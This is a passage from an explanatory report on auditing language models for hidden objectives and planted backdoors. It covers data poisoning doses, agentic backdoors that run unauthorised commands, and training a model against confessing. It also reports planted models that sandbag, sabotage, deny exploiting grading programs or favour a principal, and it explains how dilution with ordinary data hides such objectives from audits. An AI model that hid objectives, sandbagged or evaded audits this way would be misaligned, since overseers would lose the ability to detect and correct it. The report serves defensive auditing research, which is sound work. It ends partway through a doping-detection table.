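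A grade of 2 means that the agent named the general subject of the training. At 1:1, the agents on average did no better than that, even though half of the training data was false documents. Most of the drop in grades had already occurred when only 4,000 of the 44,000 texts were ordinary.

Dilution also weakened the planted beliefs. Minder and colleagues measured how firmly each model believed the false facts with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a task in which the model judged which of two accounts was more likely. The Llama model's beliefs weakened noticeably as its trace disappeared, but the Qwen and Gemma models kept most of theirs as the trace faded. The Qwen and Gemma results are more worrying for an auditor because they suggest that a dose can be large enough to plant a false belief but too small for this method to detect.

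Training the Qwen model on fewer false documents, instead of adding ordinary ones, weakened both the trace and the beliefs. A more direct attempt to keep the trace from forming during training made only a modest difference.

The trace was more persistent in models that learned to give bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into that training, the trace became weaker but didn't disappear. An agent that used it still described the training better than a black-box agent allowed 50 questions. The models also kept giving misaligned answers, at a rate that depended much more on the subject of the advice than on the mixing. The detectable dose therefore varies with the objective, even for a single method.

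### The overfitting explanation

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting, which also explains the effect of ordinary text. When every training example is about cakes, training doesn't penalise the model for favouring cake-related words everywhere.

Ordinary text penalises a model that always leans towards cakes, because such a model predicts other subjects badly. Training then favours a model that leans towards cakes only when the text is about baking. That model can still have learned every false fact about baking, but training doesn't reward it for favouring cake-related words while processing a railway timetable, so an auditor who looks only at unrelated text will find little. This would also explain why so little ordinary text was enough, since even a few thousand examples penalise a constant lean towards cakes.

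To test whether the shift really helped the models with their training data, the researchers combined the activations of the suspect and the reference:

h_mixed = P h_reference + (I − P) h_suspect, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the average shift. P keeps the part of the activations along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. If δ is (0, 0, 0.6), P keeps the third number. Suppose the suspect computes (1, 2, 5) and the reference computes (1, 3, 4) for the same token. The mixed activations are (1, 2, 4), with the first two numbers from the suspect and the third from the reference.

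The suspect continued its computation from the mixed activations, and the researchers calculated

effect = prediction error with the mixed activations − prediction error with the suspect's own activations

The prediction error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the overfitting explanation is right, removing the shift should increase the error on the false documents and reduce it on ordinary text.

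Both predictions held in the Qwen and Llama models, but in the Gemma model the error rose slightly on ordinary text as well as on the false documents. When the researchers made the same replacement along 64 unrelated directions, Gemma's error on ordinary text rose by a similar amount, probably because fine-tuning had changed that model so much that any replacement disrupted it. The explanation therefore has good support in two models and partial support in the third.

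In the models diluted at a ratio of 1:2, removing the shift affected the false documents only about half as much as it did without dilution, even though these models had trained for three times as many steps, which should have made the replacement more disruptive.

The explanation also fits the finding that chat training, which is much broader, leaves no clear trace. Minder and colleagues checked three chatbots and found only one possible exception, a set of seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at a single position in a Qwen model. They also examined three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on questions about medical, food or remote-sensing images. The trace was almost absent, but an agent could sometimes use it to work out the purpose of the training.

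It's hard to know which of these cases a secret loyalty would resemble. Examples that cover many subjects, as those in chat training do, might leave almost nothing for this method to detect. But if they all favour the same person, the model could overfit to that common subject.

### The same dose with another method

Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining, which counts the words whose scores rise most, against the Activation Difference Lens on versions of the Qwen model trained on false claims about baking. Diff Mining did better at every dilution ratio from 1:0 to 1:2. Dilution weakened both methods' signals, but Diff Mining recovered useful information from mixtures in which the Lens performed poorly.

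The difference probably comes from the information each method discards. The Lens averages the activations into one shift for each position, so it depends on a strong and constant signal. Diff Mining compares the scores of every word at each position, so it can detect a rise in a word's score even if the word remains very improbable.

The comparison covers only one model and one subject. It also used the Lens with the logit lens, which Minder and colleagues had found less informative than their main way of turning activations into words, so Diff Mining's advantage over the best version of the Lens may be smaller than the comparison suggests. Even so, a dose that hides an objective from one method may not hide it from another, so the detectable dose depends on the method as well as the data.

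An auditor can also lower the detectable dose by measuring more. Kocher and colleagues tried different amounts of text on the model in which false documents made up two-thirds of the data. Diff Mining worked well with a few hundred texts and about ten positions in each, and worse with fewer. Ordinary statistics would predict this. Suppose training shifts some measurement by an average of d, and the measurement varies by s from one text to the next. The average over n independent texts has an error of about s/√n, so the shift stands out when

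d > z · s / √n

where a larger z gives fewer false alarms. If s = 1 and z = 3, an auditor with 100 texts can see a shift of 0.3, and one with 10,000 texts can see a shift of 0.03. To detect a shift ten times smaller, the auditor needs a hundred times as much text.

More text doesn't help with every kind of error, however. Legitimate training also shifts a model's scores consistently, and averaging makes those shifts clearer too. Kocher and colleagues noticed that adding ordinary web text often moved pornographic words up the list. They suspect that the web text contained such language and that the model's earlier chat training had suppressed it. An auditor could mistake these words for part of a hidden objective. The auditor could identify them by training a control model on the ordinary text alone.

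There is less evidence about how dilution affects comparisons of weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues used at least 20% backdoor examples, so an auditor can't tell from their results whether the same methods would find a backdoor if backdoor examples made up 1% of the fine-tuning data.

### Why the number of examples can matter more than the share

The mixing experiments changed the share of concealed data and kept the number of examples fixed. For simple backdoors, the number seems to decide whether the behaviour takes hold. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents can be enough. The finding comes from 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones saw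 far more ordinary data.

The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They saw no successful backdoor with 100 documents, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller, but the backdoor was similarly strong in both.

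Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the backdoor worked if the number of concealed examples stayed the same. The narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted was similarly resistant to dilution.

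This may be partly because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra dilution. Ordinary documents also rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo the response. Still, when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German gradually weakened.

Together, these results describe the worst case for an auditor. If the effect depends on the number of concealed examples but the trace depends on their share, a developer can add ordinary data to hide the objective without weakening it. A method that loses most of its signal when the concealed share falls from 100% to 91% is unlikely to find a share of 0.00016%.

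But the two thresholds come from different experiments, so an auditor can't simply combine them. Souly and colleagues measured whether their backdoors worked and whether the models otherwise behaved normally. They did not look for traces in the activations, so the detectable dose for those backdoors is unknown. Minder and colleagues planted false beliefs, which are a different kind of objective from a fixed response to a phrase, and in the Llama model those beliefs became weaker with dilution. An auditor needs both thresholds measured for the same objective in the same model.

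### When ordinary data strengthens the objective

Dilution can make a planted behaviour stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 number lists from a teacher model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added enough ordinary lists to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained a particular name, and never otherwise.

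Extra training time doesn't explain this, because training for just as long on the original lists alone had no effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary examples provide a contrast from which the model learns when the behaviour applies. Ordinary data that closely resembled the concealed examples strengthened the behaviour, while unrelated data weakened it but didn't eliminate it. The model still needed a minimum number of concealed examples.

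Another of their experiments involved more serious behaviour. Adding ordinary answers to training examples of cheating on graded tasks raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 16% under one system prompt. Under a normal system prompt, the rate stayed about the same as before training.

Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset's size fixed and varied the share of concealed examples. The effect was strongest at intermediate shares and absent when the examples were all ordinary or all concealed. This complicates a dose-response table like the one above, in which the objective becomes stronger with every increase in the dose.

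An auditor who fine-tunes a copy of the model on a suspicious dataset alone might see no change and wrongly conclude that the data is harmless. It would be safer to train one copy on the whole training mixture and another on the same mixture without that dataset, then compare the two. This takes more compute and requires the rest of the training data.

### Larger models and more complex behaviour

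Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later stages of training, and whether more complex behaviour needs more data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed the first question directly and provided some evidence on the second. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 from scratch on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of which concealed a backdoor. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an unauthorised command when it encountered a trigger.

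The next table gives results for two triggers at a dose of 0.1%. Each figure is the share of test prompts for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The same dose had more effect in larger models, so size did not protect them. But the largest model was much smaller than a leading commercial one. The choice of trigger mattered as much as model size. An auditor who had measured the effective dose with trigger B would have greatly underestimated the danger from trigger A.

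The 4-billion-parameter model still sometimes produced the command when the dose was 0.0005%, or one part in 200,000. That is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Doses of about this size reliably produced gibberish but only sometimes produced the more complex behaviour. This suggests that complex behaviour takes more data, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

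Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pre-training, the backdoored 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On prompts without a trigger, the backdoored agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

The effective dose may also depend on when someone measures it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoned data varies with its size and changes during training. Those experiments measured how much the poisoned data harmed predictions of clean text, so the pattern may differ for a hidden behaviour.

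So 250 documents is a poor estimate of the dose a broad secret loyalty would need, which is probably higher. That would help the auditor. A model has to learn only one association to produce gibberish after a phrase, whereas a model with a broad loyalty has to recognise many situations in which it could help its principal, choose a suitable action in each, and avoid revealing the reason. Later training is also more likely to interfere with a broad loyalty, because ordinary conversations include many situations where it would apply and give examples of normal behaviour in them.

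Some evidence points the other way, because models can draw broad conclusions from narrow data. Clarke and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4.1 learned to answer questions about birds using 208 outdated American names. It then began to sound like someone from the 19th century on other subjects too. It didn't need examples of 19th-century views on each subject because it already had a general idea of the period. A capable model might similarly fill in much of a loyalty from a few examples, particularly if it already knows a lot about the principal. Until researchers measure this, an auditor shouldn't assume that a broad objective requires a large dose.

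### What theory rules out

A better method will not always be able to detect what the comparison misses. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that someone can give certain simple kinds of network a backdoor that no practical test can find in the finished weights.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, worked out conditions under which a defence is possible. They imagine an attacker who changes a function so that it gives a different output for one input, the trigger. The defender receives a function and an input, and has to decide whether the input is a trigger. Their proof of an efficient defence requires that:

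- chance determines the trigger, so the attacker's method has to work for most inputs and can't rely on a favourable one;
- the changed function agrees with the original on almost all inputs;
- the function belongs to a class simple enough for a computer to learn efficiently from examples.

When these conditions hold, the defender can collect the function's outputs on random inputs and learn a copy from them. The trigger almost certainly isn't among those inputs, so the copy is unlikely to reproduce the backdoor. If the copy and the original disagree about a new input, that input may be the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues use a similar idea in activation-matched fine-tuning, which trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts.

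The proof offers limited reassurance about secret loyalties, because whoever plants a loyalty chooses the condition that activates it and is very unlikely to choose at random. Large language models may also be too complex to meet the third condition. Christiano and colleagues show that, if certain cryptographic methods for disguising programs are secure, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size. Their defence is also applied to an input after it arrives, so it is closer to monitoring a model in use than to auditing one before release.

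None of these results means that ordinary training on diluted data produces an undetectable objective. The cryptographic backdoors are deliberately constructed, and an insider who can only add examples to a dataset has much less control over the weights. The impossibility proof by Goldwasser and colleagues applies to an auditor who has only the finished model, not to one who also has checkpoints and a trustworthy training record.

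## Measure the audit's detection rate with planted models

When an audit finds nothing, either the model is clean or the audit missed something. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden objective, and the audit wrongly flags 2% of clean models. If the audit catches 90% of hidden objectives, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches only 20%, the chance is still about 8%. The auditor therefore needs to know the audit's detection rate, and can measure it by running the audit on planted models, whose hidden objectives someone else already knows.

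The World Anti-Doping Agency tests laboratories in a similar way, by sending them samples whose contents it knows. It disguises some as ordinary athletes' samples so that the staff don't know they are being tested. A blind test of an AI audit needs clean models as well as planted ones, because an auditor who flagged every model would have a detection rate of 100%.

### Four teams and one planted model

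In March 2025, Anthropic ran a blind test with its model that seeks high scores from grading programs and denies doing so. The researchers who trained the model kept its objective secret from four teams of auditors. The teams first explored the model freely, then Anthropic showed them one of the model's odd behaviours and asked them to find the cause and everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to explain that the model was exploiting errors in the grading programs and list the 52 errors it believed they had.

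VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the three teams with the model's weights and a sample of its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed.

The training data seems to have mattered more than the weights. The successful teams all found the few documents that had taught the model about the errors, and could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it. One researcher on the fastest team did this in 90 minutes by searching the features in the model's activations. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the researcher's prompt worked equally well. The features were more useful for explaining a particular answer. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, a search for similar text found only recipes, but the features active at that moment included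 some about grading errors. Switching these features on and off showed that they had caused the behaviour.

Three of the four teams succeeded, but this doesn't establish a sensitivity of 75%, because all four examined the same model, knew something was wrong with it, and had different access. The test included no clean model, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real case may have no small set of documents that explains everything.

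Later attempts on the same objective had less success. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated agent solved the game 13% of the time, or 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an open copy of the planted model, built from the same documents. Asking the original model to write the user's side of a conversation revealed the objective in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a text about "the assistant" revealed it in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero for the copy. Detection therefore depends on both the objective and how it was planted.

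### A test with clean models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added clean models to an audit for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that did not, and another team had to tell them apart. Two of the clean models had harmless odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages halfway through an answer, so detecting fine-tuning was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

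The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models without training them, then another 80 in which they could train them. The percentages below show how likely the auditors thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one kind of task | 93% | 49% |
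| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

They classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model clean would have given three correct answers. After the first phase, they also wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

The auditors had relied mostly on reading the models' answers. A probe, a simple classifier that looks for signs of deception in activations, had correctly flagged Cedar. But it also reacted to the clean models' odd habits, and the auditors didn't trust it enough to act on it. They might have done better if they had measured the probe's false-alarm rate beforehand on models with similar habits.

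In the second phase, the auditors trained the models on a correct answer to a test question and checked whether the models' scores rose sharply. This training made both sandbagging models show their full ability whenever someone tried it on the right task, but the auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's task. The training also raised some clean models' scores. Taylor and colleagues say that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

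*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result from a test at Anthropic in January 2026. A human auditor received three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two clean ones, and with the help of an automated agent correctly identified all five within two hours. The agent alone singled out only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries and average scores obscured the incriminating transcripts among the roughly 2,100 it had produced, but the human auditor found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

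However, nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide their behavior, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic. The sandbagging models were built to fool the auditors. That probably explains much of the difference between the two results, although the tasks differed too. An audit's detection rate on models that conceal nothing is at best an upper limit on its detection rate for a planted loyalty.

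### AuditBench

Tests with human auditors are hard to scale. The sandbagging game took 48 person-hours per model, so testing 40 models would take one person about a year. Auditors also can't repeat a test once they know the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an automated agent as the auditor for AuditBench, their set of 56 planted models.

The models have 14 hidden behaviours, with four versions of each. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, the closest of these behaviours to a secret loyalty.

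The four versions combine two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess. The model learned the behaviour either from example conversations or from documents describing it. The milder training against confession used examples of answers that revealed nothing, while the stricter training also penalised confessions. Before any training against confession, models taught with documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models taught with conversations to about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stricter training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

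The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that each model had a hidden behaviour. In each attempt, it investigated the model using a fixed amount of text, then made up to ten guesses about the behaviour. The attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts on every model with each set of tools.

| Tools | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Plain chat and summaries from Petri, the automated auditing program | 30.9% |
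| Plain chat and a second model that writes many openings for the suspect to continue as ordinary text | 58.0% |
| Plain chat and steering towards honesty, a white-box tool | 22.3% |

The best tool was therefore a black-box one. White-box tools helped only with the easiest models.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of five white-box tools, compared with plain chat |
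|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stricter | 3.8 points lower |

Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which were taught with conversations and trained strictly against confession. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The 58.0% depends heavily on the easier models, since the tool that achieved it succeeded more than 80% of the time on those taught with documents.

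These results are already partly out of date, because *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better way of steering models towards honesty. On the AuditBench models taught with documents, the agent found 83% to 91% of behaviours with the new tool, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the original tool. The improvement held for both kinds of training against confession, but the paper gives no results for models taught with conversations, which had been harder to audit. An auditor should repeat the test whenever the tools change.

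AuditBench measures only sensitivity, because every model has a hidden behaviour and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. It also can't be used to find the smallest dose an audit can detect. For every model taught with conversations, for instance, half the training conversations demonstrated the behaviour.

### Why useful tools did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using the agent, whether the tools' output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Several tools that did well on this check did not help the agent.

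The agent had a tool for asking a model to continue ordinary text, but never used it in two-thirds of the attempts where it was available. The 58.0% came from a version of this tool that automatically wrote varied openings for the model to continue. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on the behaviours that the automatic version reliably revealed in models trained on documents.

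Other tools misled the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the suspect model about a third as often as it did without them. In half of those attempts, it asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

The agent also sometimes misread good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognises the test cases. Some of the features active in that model were about programming contest formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It did better with a model that argues against AI regulation. Features about AI governance led it to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1.

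An auditor should therefore test the complete audit, including the person or agent who interprets the results.

### The dispute over realism

Critics argue that planted models are too easy to read. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours in two small open models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each behaviour with up to seven methods, adjusting the training until the resulting models showed the behaviour about equally often. White-box tools could read some of these models far better than others. Models that learned the behaviour as part of their normal training were often harder to read than those that learned it afterwards, and models that learned it by imitating another planted model were usually much harder still.

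An auditor can't correct for this by lowering every sensitivity figure by a fixed amount, because the training methods that gave the most readable models varied with the behaviour, the tool and the original model. All these models had only about a billion parameters, so the differences may be larger or smaller in a leading commercial model.

Planted models can also be easier to detect than real ones. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined the smaller AuditBench models that were trained on documents about a fictional AI system from a fictional company. Of 18,584 texts these models wrote, 15.2% mentioned the system or the company. In a sample of 300 texts that did, 41% responded to prompts unrelated to AI, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. A real insider's model would be unlikely to do this, so a tool that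 looks for such leaks may do much better on AuditBench than in practice.

One of AuditBench's authors replied that the main results came from the larger models, and that the smaller ones had been trained in a format without reasoning, which probably explained much of the damage. Another reader thought the models were not broken but agreed that their hidden behaviours were more obvious than is ideal for testing audits, which is the part of the criticism that matters most to an auditor.

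Some planted behaviours are also fragile. Researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to obey coded instructions in its prompts, which it did about 82% of the time. After further training on 500 ordinary examples, it obeyed them only 8% of the time. Training it to be honest raised its confession rate from under 1% to 59%, but by then it had mostly stopped obeying the instructions. Auditors who retrain a model could therefore erase the objective and still count the confession as a success.

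Planted models can also make audits look worse than they are. Some may barely show the planted behaviour, and an auditor who finds nothing in them may be right. Kane and colleagues used only AuditBench models that clearly showed the planted behaviour. In a separate experiment, they tried ten prompting techniques on five planted models of their own and on five controls without the hidden behaviour. The controls showed the behaviour as often as the planted models did. Without the controls, the researchers could have mistaken the planted models' answers for detections. Training a small share of the weights on examples of the behaviour did separate the two groups.

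The main argument for planted models is that nobody has a collection of real hidden objectives with known answers. A planted model can also be useful without being realistic. A discussion of *Three types of model organism* distinguishes models built to resemble a real case from worst-case models, which set an upper limit on how hard detection can be. It is hard to know which kind one has. Taylor and Bloom's *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* gives reasons its models could be unrealistically hard to catch, such as underperforming without reasoning about it first, and reasons they could be unrealistically easy.

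The critics' case is stronger for models that develop bad goals by accident. Someone who plants a secret loyalty trains a model on purpose, as researchers do, and Taylor and colleagues make the same point about a malicious developer who wants to fool evaluators. But a researcher may choose the most convenient method, while an insider will choose one that is hard to detect. The auditor should therefore give most weight to the group of planted models that is hardest to detect, which for AuditBench means a success rate nearer 22% than 58%.

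### How to run a blind test

A useful test could work like this:

1. A team that is separate from the auditors makes the planted models from a copy of the developer's own model. The team varies the principals, the behaviours and the training methods.
2. The team uses at least four doses, from one that is too small to work to one that is clearly sufficient, and checks that each planted objective really appears under its intended conditions.
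3. The team makes clean models with a similar amount of harmless training on the same subjects. Some clean models should have odd but harmless habits.
4. Someone outside both teams gives the models random names, adds the real suspect to the set, and publishes a hash of the answers. The auditors don't know how many models are planted or which one is the suspect.
5. The auditors write down their procedure and their threshold for an alarm before they start. They examine each model separately, without comparing it with the others in the test, because a real audit usually has only one suspect.
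6. An independent judge scores the reports by rules fixed in advance, and only then does anyone reveal the answers.

Scoring rules can greatly change the measured detection rate. *Distill to Detect* (2026) ran 30 independent sessions on each model and counted a detection only if the final report named the actual preference, such as a preference for owls. A report that the model "seems biased" counted as a miss. Similarly, an audit for secret loyalties should count as a detection only if it names the principal within one or two guesses. Any accusation against a clean model, even a vague one, is a false alarm.

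### How many models are enough

Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. Let m be the audit's true miss rate, which is 1 minus its sensitivity. The chance that it misses none of n planted models is

(1 − m)^n

To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible, the auditor sets this chance to 5% and solves for m:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An audit that misses 14% of hidden objectives would still find all of them in a set of 20 planted models about 5% of the time. A perfect score on 20 models therefore shows with 95% confidence only that the audit detects at least 86% of hidden objectives. If the audit misses some models, the upper limit on its miss rate is the rate at which it would miss that many or fewer 5% of the time.

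| Planted models | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 63% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 20 | 2 | 28% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |

The first row corresponds to the test by Treutlein and colleagues, in which the auditor found all three saboteurs. That result alone doesn't rule out that the audit would miss more than half of such models.

The same formula applies to false alarms. If the auditors flag none of 40 clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be about 7%. Showing that it is below 2% takes 149 clean models with no alarms. Bulut could test that many clean updates because the model was very small, but making that many versions of a leading commercial model would be expensive.

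Repeated attempts on one model can't replace additional models. The AuditBench agent made 896 attempts with each set of tools, but on only 56 models, which had 14 behaviours between them. Repetition shows how much the agent's success on those models depends on luck, but little about how it would do on a behaviour outside the set. Twenty nearly identical planted models also provide much less evidence than the formula assumes.

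Auditors need a separate limit for each dose. A test with 20 planted models at each of four doses and 40 clean models involves 120 models in total. Auditing them would take 5,760 person-hours at the pace of the sandbagging game, or about 48 at the pace of Treutlein and colleagues' auditor, who had an agent's help. Suppose the auditors find all 20 models planted with 1,000 examples, but only 9 of the 20 planted with 300. They can report a sensitivity of at least 86% at 1,000 examples, and should warn that the audit misses about half of the objectives planted with 300.

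These limits account for chance, but not for training methods the planting team never tried. One group of planted models should therefore come from people who know the audit well and are trying to defeat it. The sandbagging game met this condition only in part, because its rules let the makers train their models against black-box tests but not against detectors that read activations. The auditor should report results for the models built to escape separately, because a good average that includes easier models could hide a complete failure on them.

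## How the athlete passport sets personal limits, and how it handles small doses

An auditor can test planted models to learn which doses an audit detects, but must also decide how much change is normal for one model. Sports authorities use the athlete passport to make a similar decision about every blood sample, and researchers have tested how well the passport works when doses are small.

### From one limit for everyone to personal ranges

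EPO went on sale in 1989, and for about a decade laboratories had no test for it. *Examining the Current and Future Scientific Field of Antidoping* (Faiss and Pavot, 2020) describes its use in those years as endemic in endurance sports such as cycling and Nordic skiing. The international ski and cycling federations introduced a "no-start" rule that barred anyone with a haematocrit above 50% from racing. In 1999, officials used the rule to exclude the leader of the Giro d'Italia shortly before the finish.

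Athletes could adjust their doping to stay under a fixed limit. *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO* (Ashenden, Gough and colleagues, 2011) describes how cross-country skiers' average haemoglobin concentration fell from 162 g/L in 1997–1999 to 148 g/L after their federation expanded blood testing. It then rose slowly again while the share of reticulocytes (young red blood cells) fell. The researchers who noticed this thought skiers had probably found new ways to manipulate their blood.

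Fixed limits also caused problems in urine tests. To detect testosterone doping, laboratories measure the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related natural hormone, and treat a ratio above 4 as suspicious. A gene variant lowers this ratio, and Dragčević and colleagues cite a study that found the variant in 80% of Asian athletes but only 6.9% of Caucasian ones. An athlete with a natural ratio of 0.2 could raise it tenfold and still be at only half the limit.

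Cycling adopted the passport first, in 2008 according to Cyclingnews' *The anti-doping frontier* and in 2009 according to Faiss and Pavot. WADA followed in December 2009 and added a module for steroids in 2014. The International Testing Agency's guide, *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)*, now lists a third module for growth hormone.

The blood module relies mainly on the haemoglobin concentration and on a number that combines it with the percentage of reticulocytes:

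OFF-score = haemoglobin in g/L − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

An athlete with 150 g/L of haemoglobin and 1% reticulocytes has an OFF-score of 90. When someone stops taking EPO, the extra red cells remain for weeks while the body makes fewer new ones. Haemoglobin is then high and reticulocytes are low, so the score rises.

### How the range adapts

The passport's adaptive model predicts where an athlete's next value should fall. It begins with what is known about comparable clean athletes and relies more on the athlete's own results as they come in:

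1. The model starts from the average of the comparison group and from two kinds of variation. The between-athlete standard deviation (SD) describes how much athletes' personal averages differ, and the within-athlete SD describes how much one athlete's values vary from sample to sample.
2. From these, it calculates a range for the first sample.
3. If the sample falls outside the range, the software flags it.
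4. The model then updates its estimate of the athlete's personal average and calculates a range for the next sample.

Let m be the current estimate of the athlete's average, V the variance of that estimate (a measure of its uncertainty), and σ the within-athlete SD. At the start, m is the group's average and V is the square of the between-athlete SD. If values follow a normal distribution, the 99% range is

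m ± 2.576 × √(V + σ²)

After a new value x, the model calculates

V_new = 1 / (1/V + 1/σ²)

m_new = V_new × (m/V + x/σ²)

Suppose the group's average haemoglobin is 150 g/L, with a between-athlete SD of 8 and a within-athlete SD of 5. Then V is 64, σ² is 25, and the square root of their sum is about 9.4, so the first range is 150 ± 24. The next table shows how the range narrows for an athlete whose samples average 150.

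| Samples so far | 99% range for the next sample |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150 ± 24.3 |
| 1 | 150 ± 16.9 |
| 2 | 150 ± 15.3 |
| 5 | 150 ± 14.0 |
| 10 | 150 ± 13.5 |
| No limit | 150 ± 12.9 |

The first sample accounts for most of the narrowing in the athlete's range, because the largest uncertainty at the start is about their personal average. Later samples narrow the range slowly. It can never be tighter than ± 12.9, because the athlete's own values would still vary even if their average were known exactly.

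The range also shifts toward the athlete's own average. If one athlete's first five samples average 140 and another's average 162, their upper limits become about 155 and 175. The software would then flag a value of 160 for the first athlete and accept it for the second. Before they gave any samples, it would have accepted 160 for both.

In an example with similar figures from Ashenden and colleagues, the group's average is 148 g/L and the upper limit for a first sample is 172. One athlete's first value is 134, so the upper limit for that athlete's next sample drops to 156.

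Dragčević and colleagues report that the official model's starting values depend on sex, age, ancestry and type of sport. The model tracks four blood markers, including the OFF-score and a score that combines seven measurements. The software also checks the whole sequence of results, so it can flag unusual swings even when every value is within range.

The simple formula takes the within-athlete SD from the group, which means that it treats everyone's blood as equally variable. Berthelot, Gelein and colleagues (2025), in *Z-scores-based methods and their application to biological monitoring*, warn that this can introduce bias. They describe methods that use only the athlete's own results. With k earlier samples that have an average x̄ and a standard deviation s, the range is

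x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t comes from Student's distribution and is larger when there are few samples. With five earlier samples and s = 5, the 99% range is ± 25, as wide as the adaptive model's range before it has seen the athlete at all. With 20 samples, it is ± 15. Cyclists in their federation's passport programme gave about 8 to 12 samples a year when Ashenden and colleagues wrote, so a range this narrow would take around two years.

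### Why a small rise can stay inside the range

Consider again the athlete with an average of 150 and five earlier samples. If doping raises the athlete's average haemoglobin, the chance that the next sample exceeds the upper limit depends on the size of the rise and how strict the limit is.

| Rise in average haemoglobin | Chance of a flag with a 99% range | Chance of a flag with a 99.9% range |
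|---|---|---|
| 5 g/L | 4% | 0.5% |
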